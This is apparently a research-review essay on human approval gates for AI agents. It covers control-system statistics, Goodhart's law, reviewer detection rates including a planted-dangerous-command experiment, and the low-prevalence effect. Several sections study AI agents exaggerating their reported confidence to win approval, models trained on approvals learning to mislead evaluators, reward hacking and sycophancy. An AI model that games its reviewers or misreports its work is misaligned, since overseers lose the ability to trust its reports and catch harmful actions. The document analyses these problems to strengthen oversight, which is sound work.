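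The economics blog Worthwhile Canadian Initiative later drew a statistical lesson from it, in a post that The American Prospect quotes at length. A passenger who knows nothing about cars watches someone drive on a hilly road. The accelerator pedal and the road both go up and down, but the speed stays the same. The passenger finds no correlation between speed and either the pedal or the hills, and could easily conclude that neither affects speed. In fact both do, and the driver is good at using the pedal to offset the hills.

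Similarly, the temperature of a house with good heating and air conditioning would show no correlation with the use of either, as Slime Mold Time Mold (2022) point out in *Control and Correlation*. Kennaway (2015) argues in *When causation does not imply correlation* that this is a general property of control systems, since their purpose is to hold something constant against disturbances. They can leave no detectable correlation between variables with a strong causal connection, and a very high correlation between variables with no direct causal connection.

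Suppose a team tries to keep an agent's approval rate at 95% by adjusting how much difficult work it gets. Reviewers reject 1% of its easy proposals and 20% of its hard ones, so the rate is 95% when about 21% of proposals are hard. The agent then improves, and reviewers reject only 10% of hard proposals. The approval rate rises, so the team assigns more hard work until the rate returns to 95%, when about 44% of proposals are hard. Because the approval rate is back where it started, the team has to look at the share of hard work to see the improvement.

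Even a rising share of hard proposals doesn't necessarily mean the agent has improved. Suppose the agent stays the same, but reviewers who used to catch every bad proposal begin to miss half of the bad hard ones. They now reject 10% of hard proposals. Because oversight got worse, the team's rule doubles the share of hard proposals to 44%, and about 4.4% of all the agent's proposals are now bad ones that reviewers approve.

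Could a statistician recover the hidden relationship? The post about the driver denies that including both pedal and hills in a regression would help, because the two move in lockstep. It also rejects the idea that watching a less skilled driver would solve the problem. *Regression, Thermostats, Causal Inference* (2021) reaches a more hopeful conclusion from a small model. Let X be the temperature outside, C the amount of cooling and Y the temperature inside. The owner aims for a temperature y₀ but makes small random errors e₁ in setting the system, and other random fluctuations e₂ affect the house:

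C = X − y₀ + e₁

Y = X − C + e₂ = y₀ − e₁ + e₂

The outside temperature has dropped out of the second equation, so Y and X are uncorrelated. But regressing Y on both X and C still gives the correct effects, equal and opposite, because the owner's random errors sometimes make the cooling a little stronger or weaker than the weather requires. If the owner made no errors, X and C would be perfectly correlated and the regression would fail, as the post about the driver claims.

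I think the disagreement comes down to where the driver's errors come from.

A driver's random errors help the statistician if they are unrelated to the hills, but consistently underestimating steep hills adds no independent variation. The method also requires a record of the outside temperature. For an approval gate, the equivalent is the true quality of the proposals, which the team was using approvals to estimate. Unless somebody judges some proposals independently, the team has no quality data for the regression.

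### Why a reviewer is not a thermometer

Davies's thermostat example in *goodhart as epistemologist* is still the best objection to a sweeping version of Goodhart's law, because the temperature reading stays accurate even when it is used for control. But once the thermostat holds the temperature steady, the reading is no longer informative about the weather or the insulation. That doesn't matter to someone who only wants a warm room. Likewise, a team can't learn how capable its agent has become from an approval rate that is being controlled.

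An agent can change its reviewer's judgement without changing the work being judged, because it often writes the explanation the reviewer reads. A furnace normally affects a thermometer only by warming the room, although a badly placed heater can also distort the reading by blowing straight onto the sensor while the rest of the room stays cold.

*Surrogate Metric Evaluation is a Causal Inference Problem*, a talk at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, argues that past correlation between a measure and a goal matters less than whether further improvements in the measure still bring matching improvements in the goal. The badly placed heater fails this test, and so does an agent whose approval rate rises because it describes the same rollbacks more persuasively.

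When a system is given autonomy because its approval rate has stayed high for some time, people often stop reviewing its actions, so the approval rate is no longer measured. Even while review continues, reviewers get tired, which can make their approvals a less reliable measure of the system's performance.

A second thermometer can usually settle doubts about the first, but human reviewers are harder to check against each other. When people labelled the risk of 125 agent actions for *Oversight Has a Capacity*, their agreement was only moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement.

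Davies limits Goodhart's law to proxies for "internal states of complex systems" that nobody can observe directly. The share of actions that are bad is such a state, and so is how much attention a reviewer pays before clicking. A thermostat's success at controlling the temperature it measures is therefore little reassurance about approval gates.

### Predictions that change what they predict

A team may go further and train a model to predict which proposals people will approve. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies predictions that influence the outcomes they predict. In its opening example, a bank predicts that a borrower is likely to default and so charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

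Ordinary machine learning looks for the model with the smallest average error on a fixed body of data. Perdomo and colleagues let the data depend on the model. Using a model with settings θ results in a distribution of cases, D(θ), and the model's performative risk is its average error on that distribution. In practice, teams usually retrain on whatever data the last model generated. If retraining eventually returns the same model, that model is performatively stable, meaning that no other model would have a smaller average error on the data the stable model generates. A stable model need not have the lowest performative risk, because a different model might generate data that are easier to predict.

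Their coin-flip example shows the difference, and it also applies to approvals. Suppose reviewers approve 70% of one kind of request and 30% of another when they see no prediction. The team then displays a predicted approval rate on each prompt. For every 10 points the prediction is above or below 50%, the actual approval rate moves 2 points in the same direction.

For the more popular kind of request, the sequence goes like this:

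- The first model predicts 70%. Reviewers see that figure and approve 74%.
- The team retrains, and the new model predicts 74%. Reviewers approve 74.8%.
- Further retraining brings both the prediction and the approval rate to 75%, where they stay.

The 75% model is stable, and its predictions match the approval log perfectly. But the display itself accounts for five percentage points of the approval rate, and the proposals are no better than before. A stable model can therefore predict approvals accurately and still be wrong about the quality of the proposals.

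The model with the lowest performative risk is more troubling. When risk is measured by squared error, this model predicts about 83% approval, and reviewers approve about 77%. Its prediction is too high, but it also makes reviewers' answers more uniform and so easier to predict, which reduces the error by more than the exaggeration adds. A developer who cared only about predicting approvals accurately would therefore have a reason to push reviewers further towards "yes". *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) describes the related problem that predictors can actively shape the data and still make predictions that are computationally indistinguishable from the true outcomes. Passing a test of indistinguishability doesn't establish that a predictor is useful.

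This can happen even when reviewers aren't acting strategically. The survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025) explains that performative prediction makes assumptions about how smoothly people's data respond to a model, without needing to specify what those people want. Perdomo and colleagues treat deliberate gaming as a special case.

Retraining settles in this example because each correction is only a fifth as large as the one before. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it settles whenever the loss function is smooth and strongly convex (roughly, bowl-shaped) and the data don't change too sharply when the model changes. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never settle. The theory also assumes that the same model always produces the same response, which is doubtful for human reviewers. A reviewer who has seen a prompt thousands of times may respond to it differently from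 one seeing it for the first time.

### When an agent's confidence earns permission

Gaming is sometimes predictable enough for a gate to account for it. In *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, Lovén and Tarkoma (2026) consider an agent that reports its action's probability of success, such as the 0.91 confidence score in Baqar and colleagues' sample rollback proposal. A scoring rule rewards the agent for accuracy once the outcome is known, but the same report also determines whether the agent gets approval, which it values too.

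Suppose the score uses squared error, so an agent that believes the probability of success is p but reports r loses (r − p)². Suppose also that approval is worth 0.01 to the agent on the same scale, and that the team wants to approve only actions with at least an 80% chance of success. If the team sets the threshold at 80%, an agent that believes its chance is 71% will claim 80%, because it loses only 0.0081 by exaggerating and gains 0.01 from approval.

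If the team sets the threshold at 90%, an agent with a belief of 80% is just willing to claim 90%, and loses exactly 0.01 by doing so. An agent with a belief of 79% isn't willing. The gate now approves exactly the actions the team wants, but every agent with a belief between 80% and 90% reports 90%, so the number is much less useful for reporting what agents believe.

Lovén and Tarkoma prove that this conflict is unavoidable whenever perfect sorting is possible, because the best approval rule then gives some agents a reason to misreport their confidence. If the chance of approval instead rose linearly with reported confidence, agents would still exaggerate, but the team could usually correct for it. However, that rule would approve some bad actions and reject some good ones.

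The remedy depends on knowing how much the agent values approval relative to accuracy. In this example, if approval is worth more than 0.04, some agents below 80% would gain even by claiming 100%, so no threshold sorts agents perfectly. This value would be hard to estimate for a language model, which may not behave as if it had a consistent one. The result also doesn't correct for a reviewer who has stopped reading, because it concerns an agent that games its own report.

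### How the errors are distributed

The harm from selecting on a proxy depends heavily on the proxy's largest errors. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) write the measure as M = G + ξ, where G is the true goal and ξ is the error. They then keep only the options with the highest M and calculate how G changes as the selection gets stricter.

If the errors follow a normal distribution, very large ones are extremely rare, and a very high M usually still indicates a high G. If they follow a power law, very large errors are still uncommon but much more likely, and the highest values of M tend to come from them, so stricter selection can make the result worse.

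El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) mostly assume that the error is independent of the goal. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops that assumption and defines the terms differently. The 2024 definitions depend mainly on whether M and G remain correlated among the top options, while the 2025 definitions depend more on where G ends up, so the same case can have a different name in each paper.

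| Goal and error | What happens to the goal under stricter selection | 2024 term | 2025 term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both normal, independent | Keeps rising, while its correlation with the measure slowly fades | Very weak | Benign |
| Bounded goal, independent exponential error | Rises, then levels off below its maximum | Weak | Weak |
| Bounded goal, independent power-law error | Rises, then falls back to where it started | Strong | Weak |
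| Power-law error, with the largest errors where the goal is low | Eventually falls as far as it can | Infinite, if the goal has no lower limit | Strong |

Selecting on a measure can still be a good idea even when the measure loses nearly all its correlation with the goal among the top candidates. Majka and El-Mhamdi find that this holds for normal distributions even when goal and error are related, provided the goal varies more than the error. In their harmful example, a thinner tail of errors makes the goal fall faster, so the result depends on whether the large errors occur on bad options as well as on how thick the tail is.

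Selection can therefore be unsafe even if approvals correlated highly with quality before control began. El-Mhamdi and Hoang calculate that, with thick-tailed errors and a correlation of 0.9, keeping fewer than the top 49% of options may be counterproductive. Safely selecting the top 1% would require a correlation of about 0.99995. Selection can be much stricter when errors are normally distributed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rough limit for that case works out to the top 12% for a correlation of 0.9, and about one option in 50 billion for 0.99.

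El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulate a recommender whose user gradually comes to prefer whatever it has shown them. The measure used to choose the recommender underestimates how quickly this happens. Across the simulated candidates, the measure and the true goal have a correlation of 0.8. But the candidate that scores best on the measure scores 986 on the true goal, while the best candidate available scores 56,539. They don't regard this as compelling evidence about real systems. The simulation does suggest a risk for approvals, since a reviewer's idea of an acceptable proposal may also drift towards what the agent usually produces.

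An approval rate always lies between 0% and 100%, but the harm from an approved action has no such limit. One approved command that deletes a customer's only backup can outweigh years of useful rollbacks. So if G is the total value of the agent's work, the gap between the approval rate and G can have a long tail even though the approval rate can't. El-Mhamdi and Hoang raise this possibility for bounded measures in general, but they call it speculative because their theorems assume the error is independent of the goal, which isn't true here. Finding out which row of the table describes real approvals requires data, and Majka and El-Mhamdi call for studies of how often thick tails occur in practice.

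The strength of the selection also matters. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that an idealized agent, if capable enough, will cause a catastrophe by maximizing a proxy unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about the true goal. If the agent's capabilities are limited enough, it can do better with a suitable proxy than without one. A team that keeps the better of two versions each quarter selects the top 50%, just inside El-Mhamdi and Hoang's limit for thick-tailed errors at a correlation of 0.9. Keeping the best of 20 selects the top 5%, which is beyond even the limit for normal errors. Training on approvals can apply much more selection pressure than either.

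## Experiments on how well people review

To estimate how many of an agent's proposals are bad, a team needs to know its reviewers' detection rate. The team can't calculate that rate from an approval log, because nobody has marked which proposals were bad. Researchers can measure it in an experiment by planting bad proposals and counting how many the reviewers catch.

### One dangerous command per tester

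The 13.6% detection rate used in earlier calculations comes from an experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026. The company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers used Claude Code in a test environment and answered its permission prompts. Partway through each session, one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran, because only the text on the screen had changed. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what.

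Testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands. With this many people, chance leaves the rate uncertain by only about two percentage points in either direction. Auto mode, a classifier that decides in the user's place whether an action may go ahead, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the classifier alone blocked 800 commands and the testers alone blocked 6. The rest follows by subtraction:

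| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught about 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5% of those it missed. As a second check behind the classifier, they would have raised the detection rate from 89.0% to only 89.6%. So people did not make up for the classifier's weaknesses here, at least not when reviewing this casually.

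Anthropic sells Claude Code and published these results in the announcement that made auto mode the default on several of its plans. An outside vendor recorded the decisions, which is some protection against bias, but Anthropic doesn't list the dangerous commands or explain who chose them. Anthropic's article calls the participants professional testers, while its chart caption, as reproduced by the blogger Simon Willison, calls them developers. The difference matters because people can't recognize a command as dangerous if they don't know what it does.

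The testers were also not working on their own projects. Someone who believes the test machine is disposable loses nothing if a command wipes it, so they might read and understand the command and still approve it. But people who know they are being evaluated may be more careful than usual. It is hard to tell which effect was stronger.

### Did the testers get worse?

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. This is consistent with habituation, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people.

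The people who reached 50 prompts may have been less careful from the start, since someone who clicks without reading gets through prompts faster. Suppose careful testers always block 25% of dangerous commands and careless ones always block 3%. If careful testers made up 64% of the early group but only 10% of the late one, the groups would block about 17% and 5%, even though nobody became less attentive. That would be a very large difference in the share of careful testers, so habituation probably explains some of the drop, but the published figures aren't enough to tell how much.

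The late group was also fairly small. If no group blocked the command more than 17% of the time, the overall rate of 13.6% means that at most about 300 testers saw it after 50 or more prompts, and about 15 of them blocked it.

Anthropic's data count against another explanation, that the later commands were harder to recognize, because the classifier blocked the same share of commands however long the session had lasted. To separate habituation from differences between people, researchers could give every tester the same number of prompts and randomize where the dangerous one appears.

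### The missing false rejections

Anthropic reports no false-rejection rate from this experiment for either the testers or the classifier, so their detection rates are hard to interpret. A program that blocked 89% of all commands at random would also catch 89% of the dangerous ones, but it would be unusable. If the testers rejected ordinary commands as often as the planted ones, their 13.6% detection rate would not show any ability to tell the two apart.

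Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports a separate, earlier test of the classifier. The classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 real actions from the company's own staff, and missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. So the classifier clearly does not block at random, though the earlier test used different cases and possibly a different version of the classifier.

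The classifier's two stages show the tradeoff between detection and false rejections. A fast first stage, instructed to block when in doubt, missed only 6.6% of the overeager actions but blocked 8.5% of harmless ones. A slower second stage reconsiders the actions the first one flagged. This lowers false rejections to 0.4% but raises the miss rate to 17%.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Users who review the actions themselves have an advantage here because they know what they meant. Anthropic writes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully reviews every action.

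### People miss what they rarely see

Each of Anthropic's testers had to notice one bad command among many ordinary ones. Psychologists have studied a similar problem in luggage screening and medical imaging for two decades. They call the share of cases that contain a target the target's prevalence. For an agent's proposals, prevalence is the bad-action share, q.

In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% of the pictures did. Psychologists call this rise in misses the low-prevalence effect.

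In 2007, Fleck and Mitroff's *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* replicated the effect with 20 young adults, who each judged 1,400 pictures. The experimenters warned them that tools would be rare and that they should resist answering "no" automatically. The ten people in the standard version still missed about three times as many tools when 2% of pictures contained one as when 50% did.

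Experts show the effect too. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 100 old mammograms, 50 of which showed cancer, into the normal work of 14 radiologists at a hospital. They spread these over nine months so that cancers still made up only about 1% of cases. No radiologist reported noticing a planted case. Nine months after the last planted case, six of the radiologists read all 100 in a laboratory session. The radiologists had missed 15 of the 50 cancers during normal work, and all six found seven of those 15 in the laboratory.

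| Prevalence of targets | Wolfe and colleagues | Fleck and Mitroff | Evans and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% missed | 10% missed | 12% missed |
| 10% | – | 19% missed | – |
| 1–2% | 30% missed | 31% missed | 30% missed |

The hospital study is the most relevant of these to approval gates, because it measured professionals doing their normal work. It is also the least controlled. In the laboratory, the radiologists knew that they were in a study and that no patient depended on their answers. One would expect that to make them less careful, but they missed fewer cancers there.

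Looking for a tool in a picture is different from judging a database command. The volunteers knew what a hammer looks like, whereas an engineer may have to work out whether an unfamiliar command is harmful. The visual experiments support the claim that rarity increases misses, but they can't establish a miss rate for software reviewers.

### How a better agent can lower the detection rate

We can think of a reviewer as forming an impression of how suspicious each proposal looks and rejecting everything above some cutoff. Psychologists measure the cutoff (the criterion) separately from how well the impressions distinguish good cases from bad ones (sensitivity, or d′, which is different from the detection rate d).

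Suppose a reviewer's suspicion is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, averaging 0 for good proposals and 2 for bad ones. A reviewer who rejects everything above 1 catches 84% of the bad proposals and wrongly rejects 16% of the good ones. If the reviewer moves the cutoff to 2, those figures fall to 50% and 2%. The reviewer can still tell good proposals from bad ones equally well, but now needs more evidence to reject one.

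This can be sensible when bad proposals are rare. If 10 of 1,000 proposals are bad, the lower cutoff leads to about 159 mistakes, nearly all of them false rejections. The higher cutoff leads to only 28, but it lets five bad proposals through instead of one or two. The higher cutoff is therefore better if all mistakes count equally, but not if approving a bad proposal could do much more harm than rejecting a good one, for example by deleting a database.

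Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 results from 29 publications and found that low prevalence does shift people's cutoff, by 1.8 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.1). Sensitivity showed no reliable change. The true shift may be smaller, because small studies tended to report larger shifts, which can be a sign that weak results went unpublished. Caruso and colleagues also had to leave out more than half of the roughly 140 results that met their criteria.

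An agent that makes fewer mistakes can therefore make its reviewers worse at catching them. If an agent improves so that 2% of its proposals are bad instead of 10%, and its reviewers perform like Fleck and Mitroff's volunteers, the detection rate falls from 81% to 69%. The improvement still helps, because out of every 1,000 proposals, reviewers approve about 6 bad ones instead of 19. However, a team that still used the error rates it measured when 10% of proposals were bad would estimate the share of bad proposals at about 1.5%, when it is really 2%.

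The lower detection rate does more harm if the agent gets worse again, perhaps because it has moved on to unfamiliar work. If 10% of its proposals were bad again, reviewers still using their cutoff from the good period would approve 31 bad ones per 1,000 proposals, compared with 19 before the agent improved. They would probably adjust eventually, but the first mistakes after a change are often the ones a team most needs to catch.

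How quickly reviewers become less suspicious may depend on feedback. Caruso and colleagues found larger shifts when people learned after every case whether they had been right, presumably because the feedback kept confirming that targets were rare. Some experiments without feedback found no low-prevalence effect at all, including one on road hazards and one on blood cells. An engineer who approves a command and sees it work gets something like feedback on every case, but this feedback can be wrong, because a command that silently damages data may appear to have worked.

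Moving the cutoff may only partly explain why people miss rare targets. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people at 10% and 50% prevalence in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* and attributed the missed rare targets mainly to lapses of attention. If they are right, shorter review sessions might help more than reminding reviewers that bad proposals exist.

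Rarity also affects each type of target separately. Mitroff and Biggs's *The ultra-rare-item effect* analyzes millions of searches from a game in which players looked for illegal items. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. They had little chance to learn what the rarest items looked like, so the effects of rarity and unfamiliarity are hard to separate. An engineer who sees a particular kind of dangerous request once a year has the same difficulty, even if other bad requests are common.

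### Remedies that failed and remedies that helped

Making people slow down seems like an obvious remedy, but a forced delay before answering has not eliminated the effect. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, review this and several other disappointing attempts:

- An eye tracker that showed people which parts of the picture they hadn't looked at did not make their searches more thorough.
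- Video recording improved detection overall, but rare targets remained as disadvantaged as before.
- Splitting each picture into two halves made no difference.
- Having two people search reduced the effect in one study but not in another.

One change of instructions did eliminate the effect. People were asked to point to whatever looked most like a target, instead of deciding whether one was present. But this means they pick something in every picture, and somebody still has to decide whether it is a target. When researchers added that decision as a second step, the effect came back. Something similar might happen if a permission prompt asked users to name the riskiest part of a command before approving it. They would probably look at the command more closely, but they would still have to make a yes-or-no decision about something that is nearly always harmless.

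Letting people correct themselves helped in an easy task. In Fleck and Mitroff's experiment, ten volunteers could press a key to reverse their previous answer. They missed 27% of the rare tools at first, but only 10% after corrections. Many of the misses had evidently been slips, in which people saw the tool but had already pressed the wrong key. In later experiments, corrections reduced the tendency to miss rare targets but didn't eliminate it, and it was harder to reduce in difficult searches such as X-ray images of luggage. For a coding agent, this suggests that a short delay between approval and execution could prevent some accidents, though it wouldn't help a reviewer who never noticed the problem.

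Showing people more targets has worked better. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* summarizes a 2007 study by Wolfe and others that tried seven remedies. The only one that increased the detection of rare targets was inserting bursts of trials in which targets were common and people learned whether they had been right, but false alarms increased too.

Becker and colleagues scattered the extra targets through the task instead. In their first experiment, 102 students searched for a letter T among Ls. The scattered targets improved detection about as much as a concentrated burst did, and false alarms stayed rare. In a later experiment with more crowded displays, 32 students found 75.6% of the real targets with the extra ones present and 68.0% without them. A further experiment suggested that the benefit came from making targets seem more common, not from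 the feedback.

The benefit depended on which targets people saw. In the second experiment, students searched for both Ts and Os. When every extra target was a T, they became better at finding Ts but no better at finding Os. The equivalent for an agent would be to plant only requests that delete files. Reviewers might then get better at noticing deletions but still approve an email to the wrong customer.

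The number of planted targets was also large. In the first experiment, adding 50 trials with targets to 250 normal trials raised the share of displays with a target from 10% to 25%. A team that plants one bad proposal in a thousand can still use it to measure detection, but it shouldn't expect the same improvement. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* also found that planting cases did not improve sensitivity over using a second reader.

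Incentives may help too. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, rewards reduced the low-prevalence effect, and *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) found that motivation and misleading feedback about people's performance also reduced it. But deceiving employees about how often they miss things is not a practical long-term policy. Rewarding catches is easier to defend, but a reviewer who earns a bonus for every rejection has a reason to reject good proposals.

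### People checking the work of AI

An AI system is usually right, which gives a person checking its work another reason to approve it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output with less scrutiny than it warrants. *Confirmation bias* (2025) presents two studies in which people judged the output of an AI system they knew was correct most of the time, and concludes that giving such judges meaningful help is not straightforward.

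Past reliance may make the problem worse. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Nicolas Spatola (2026) describes his own experiments, in which people came to rely more over time on systems that gave direct answers than on systems that supported their own deliberation. When the system later gave wrong guidance, the people who had come to rely on it were less able to detect even obvious errors. The article is an opinion piece without sample sizes or effect sizes, so it is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

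Explanations are a popular remedy, but Spatola cites a Stanford analysis that found they help only when following the explanation is easier than doing the task unaided and people have a reason to scrutinize the result. Checking a two-line command directly is easier than reading a 20-page justification for it. Even a short justification might not help if nobody minds when the reviewer gets it wrong.

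People can also work hard at reviewing and still miss the problem. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) observed 36 people overseeing coding agents. The participants ran tests and looked through the results, but none of their checks could have revealed a silent defect, one that causes no visible failure. Some also misread the evidence. Participants' confidence was about the same on every task, although their success at finding defects varied a great deal.

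For example, a program might leave out every customer without a postcode and still print a believable total. A reviewer could run it, see that it finishes without an error and read the output without comparing the number of customers before and after. A team that monitored engagement would count this reviewer as diligent. Engagement measures can therefore help a team find reviewers who don't check the work at all, but not those who check the wrong things.

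A better display doesn't necessarily solve this either. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies of an agent that operates a computer. With the existing display, which listed the agent's steps alongside summaries, people missed small but important errors. The researchers then built an interface that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident with it, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully change. The added confidence could do harm if it persuades a team to review less.

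In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, better prompts raised detection from 45% to 76%, partly because the shortest prompt left out facts that reviewers needed. Better displays probably help most when reviewers mainly lack information. A person checking a long record may instead have the facts but fail to see which ones matter.

Another option is to let users set their own rules in advance, so that they decide once and with more thought. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) tested this in a preregistered study of overreach, which is when an agent does more than its task allows. In the initial randomized sample of 94 people, those who wrote their own rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than those who approved actions one at a time (95% confidence interval 10 to 40 points).

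When a permission prompt appeared for an overreaching action, people in the one-at-a-time group approved it 40% of the time (96 of 238). People who wrote their own rules approved 67%. But they saw prompts only for actions their rules required the agent to ask about, so this comparison doesn't show that writing rules made them less careful.

The one-at-a-time group approved 40% of overreaching actions, so it detected about 60%, more than four times the rate of Anthropic's testers. Each person in that group saw seven overreaching actions, and half of the proposals in Hossain and colleagues' experiment were unsafe, while Anthropic's testers each saw a single planted command. The low-prevalence effect would produce a difference in this direction. The experiments also used different tasks, prompts and definitions of a bad action, so the difference can't all be attributed to rarity. Measuring how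 much rarity matters when people review agents would require showing the same bad commands to similar reviewers and varying only the number of ordinary commands around them.

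## Experiments on systems trained to win approval

The people in those experiments judged proposals that were not adapted to them. Training an agent on approvals adapts it to its reviewers. To test whether its work also improves, researchers need to measure quality separately from approval.

### How judgements become a reward

The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of outputs and choose the one they prefer. A separate program, the reward model, learns to predict their choices by giving every output a score. In the standard version, the predicted probability that people prefer output A to output B is:

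P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(score of A − score of B)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of one point gives 73%. Developers then train the original model to produce outputs with higher scores. A simpler alternative, best-of-n sampling, leaves the model unchanged. It generates n outputs for each request and keeps the one with the highest score.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) distinguishes among what developers want (such as a correct program), what people approve under time pressure, and the reward used in training. Because a reward model imitates people's judgments, it also picks up their weaknesses. If reviewers tend to accept assertive or long-winded answers, the reward model gives those answers high scores, and training makes them more common.

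### Real people judging trained models

Wen and colleagues tested this on two tasks where they knew the right answers. In the first, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and wrote an argument for its choice. The researchers hired 35 experienced readers online and gave them three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the second, a model wrote a short program, and 10 students with Python experience had 10 minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run the program and write their own tests. The evaluators judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which, and earned more for correct decisions.

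The researchers trained the question-answering model in two ways, one using a reward model trained on human judgements of similar arguments and the other using a "general" reward model trained on data from a public website where users compare chatbots. For programming, they didn't have enough human judgements to train a reward model. Students in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the model when its program passed the two easiest tests for the problem. This reward only simulated human approval, but real people judged the trained model's programs.

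| | Questions, general reward | Questions, task-specific reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval rate | +9.4 points | +6.0 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Share of wrong outputs approved | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. The last row shows the share of wrong answers that evaluators failed to detect. For programs, the share they did detect fell from about 70% to 52%. Wen and colleagues calculated this rate only for problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in the difficulty of the problems can't explain the drop. After training with the task-specific reward, evaluators were wrong more often than if they had guessed.

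Evaluators worked about as hard after the model's training as before, so this was not habituation. The students spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, but more of the faulty programs passed those tests. The programs had also become harder to read, so the students depended more on testing. Error rates rose for nine of the ten students, but with so few people, the programming result only just reaches statistical significance (p = 0.049).

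When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for correctness instead of human approval, the models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. Whether training made errors harder to spot therefore depended on the reward.

### A dispute about the cause

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll describe problems they found in the code when they set out to build on these experiments. During training on the question-answering task, the program cut each passage to 482 tokens (pieces of words), although the passages averaged about 5,000. According to a language model that compared the short and full versions, 86–88% of the questions had become impossible to answer. The reward models never saw the passage, so they had no way to check the arguments they scored.

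Although a model in this position can't learn to answer correctly, it can still learn to make its answers sound correct. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training with the general reward, the model gave the same letter, either A or B, in about 98% of its answers. They then restored the full passages, switched from Llama 2 to the newer Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training.

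Chandna and colleagues concluded that the missing text was the sole cause of the problem, but their own check doesn't support this. When they kept the newer model but cut the text again, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the change of model or the added reasoning must also have contributed. They looked for reward hacking (raising a training reward by means its designers did not intend) in the form of a rising reward and falling accuracy, but a team that trains on approvals should worry even if accuracy stays flat while the reward rises.

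Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluations. They also did not retrain the programming model, for which the code had cut about a third of the problem descriptions. Wen and colleagues replied that they had limited the information deliberately, since people with little time can't check long documents either. Their original paper doesn't mention this and presents the training as standard practice.

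The finding that people approved more wrong answers after training still holds, but it is weak evidence about how often ordinary RLHF has this effect. It is better evidence about training on the judgements of reviewers who can't check the facts, like the volunteers who saw only the shortest prompt in Hossain and colleagues' experiment.

### Learning to agree

Sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, is a simpler way to gain approval. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls it a prominent example of how current training methods can go wrong and mentions a widely used chatbot that became extremely sycophantic after an update.

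According to *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), training should increase sycophancy when sycophantic answers are overrepresented among the untrained model's highest-scoring answers. Suppose a model agrees with a user's false claim in 20% of its answers. Training towards high scores will make agreement more common if 40% of the highest-scoring answers agree with the claim, whereas it would make agreement rarer if only 10% did. A team could therefore check for this problem before training by comparing the two percentages on claims it knows to be false. The paper traces the problem to a bias in the people who label the data.

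*Machine Bullshit* (2025) measured satisfaction and misleading language separately. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses received the top rating, an increase of 48%. All four kinds of misleading language that the paper tracked also became more common. On a separate set of political questions, all four increased by between 4% and 10%. Wen and colleagues' result was in the same direction, although an evasive or empty answer is not necessarily wrong.

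### Simulated users, and harm that averages hide

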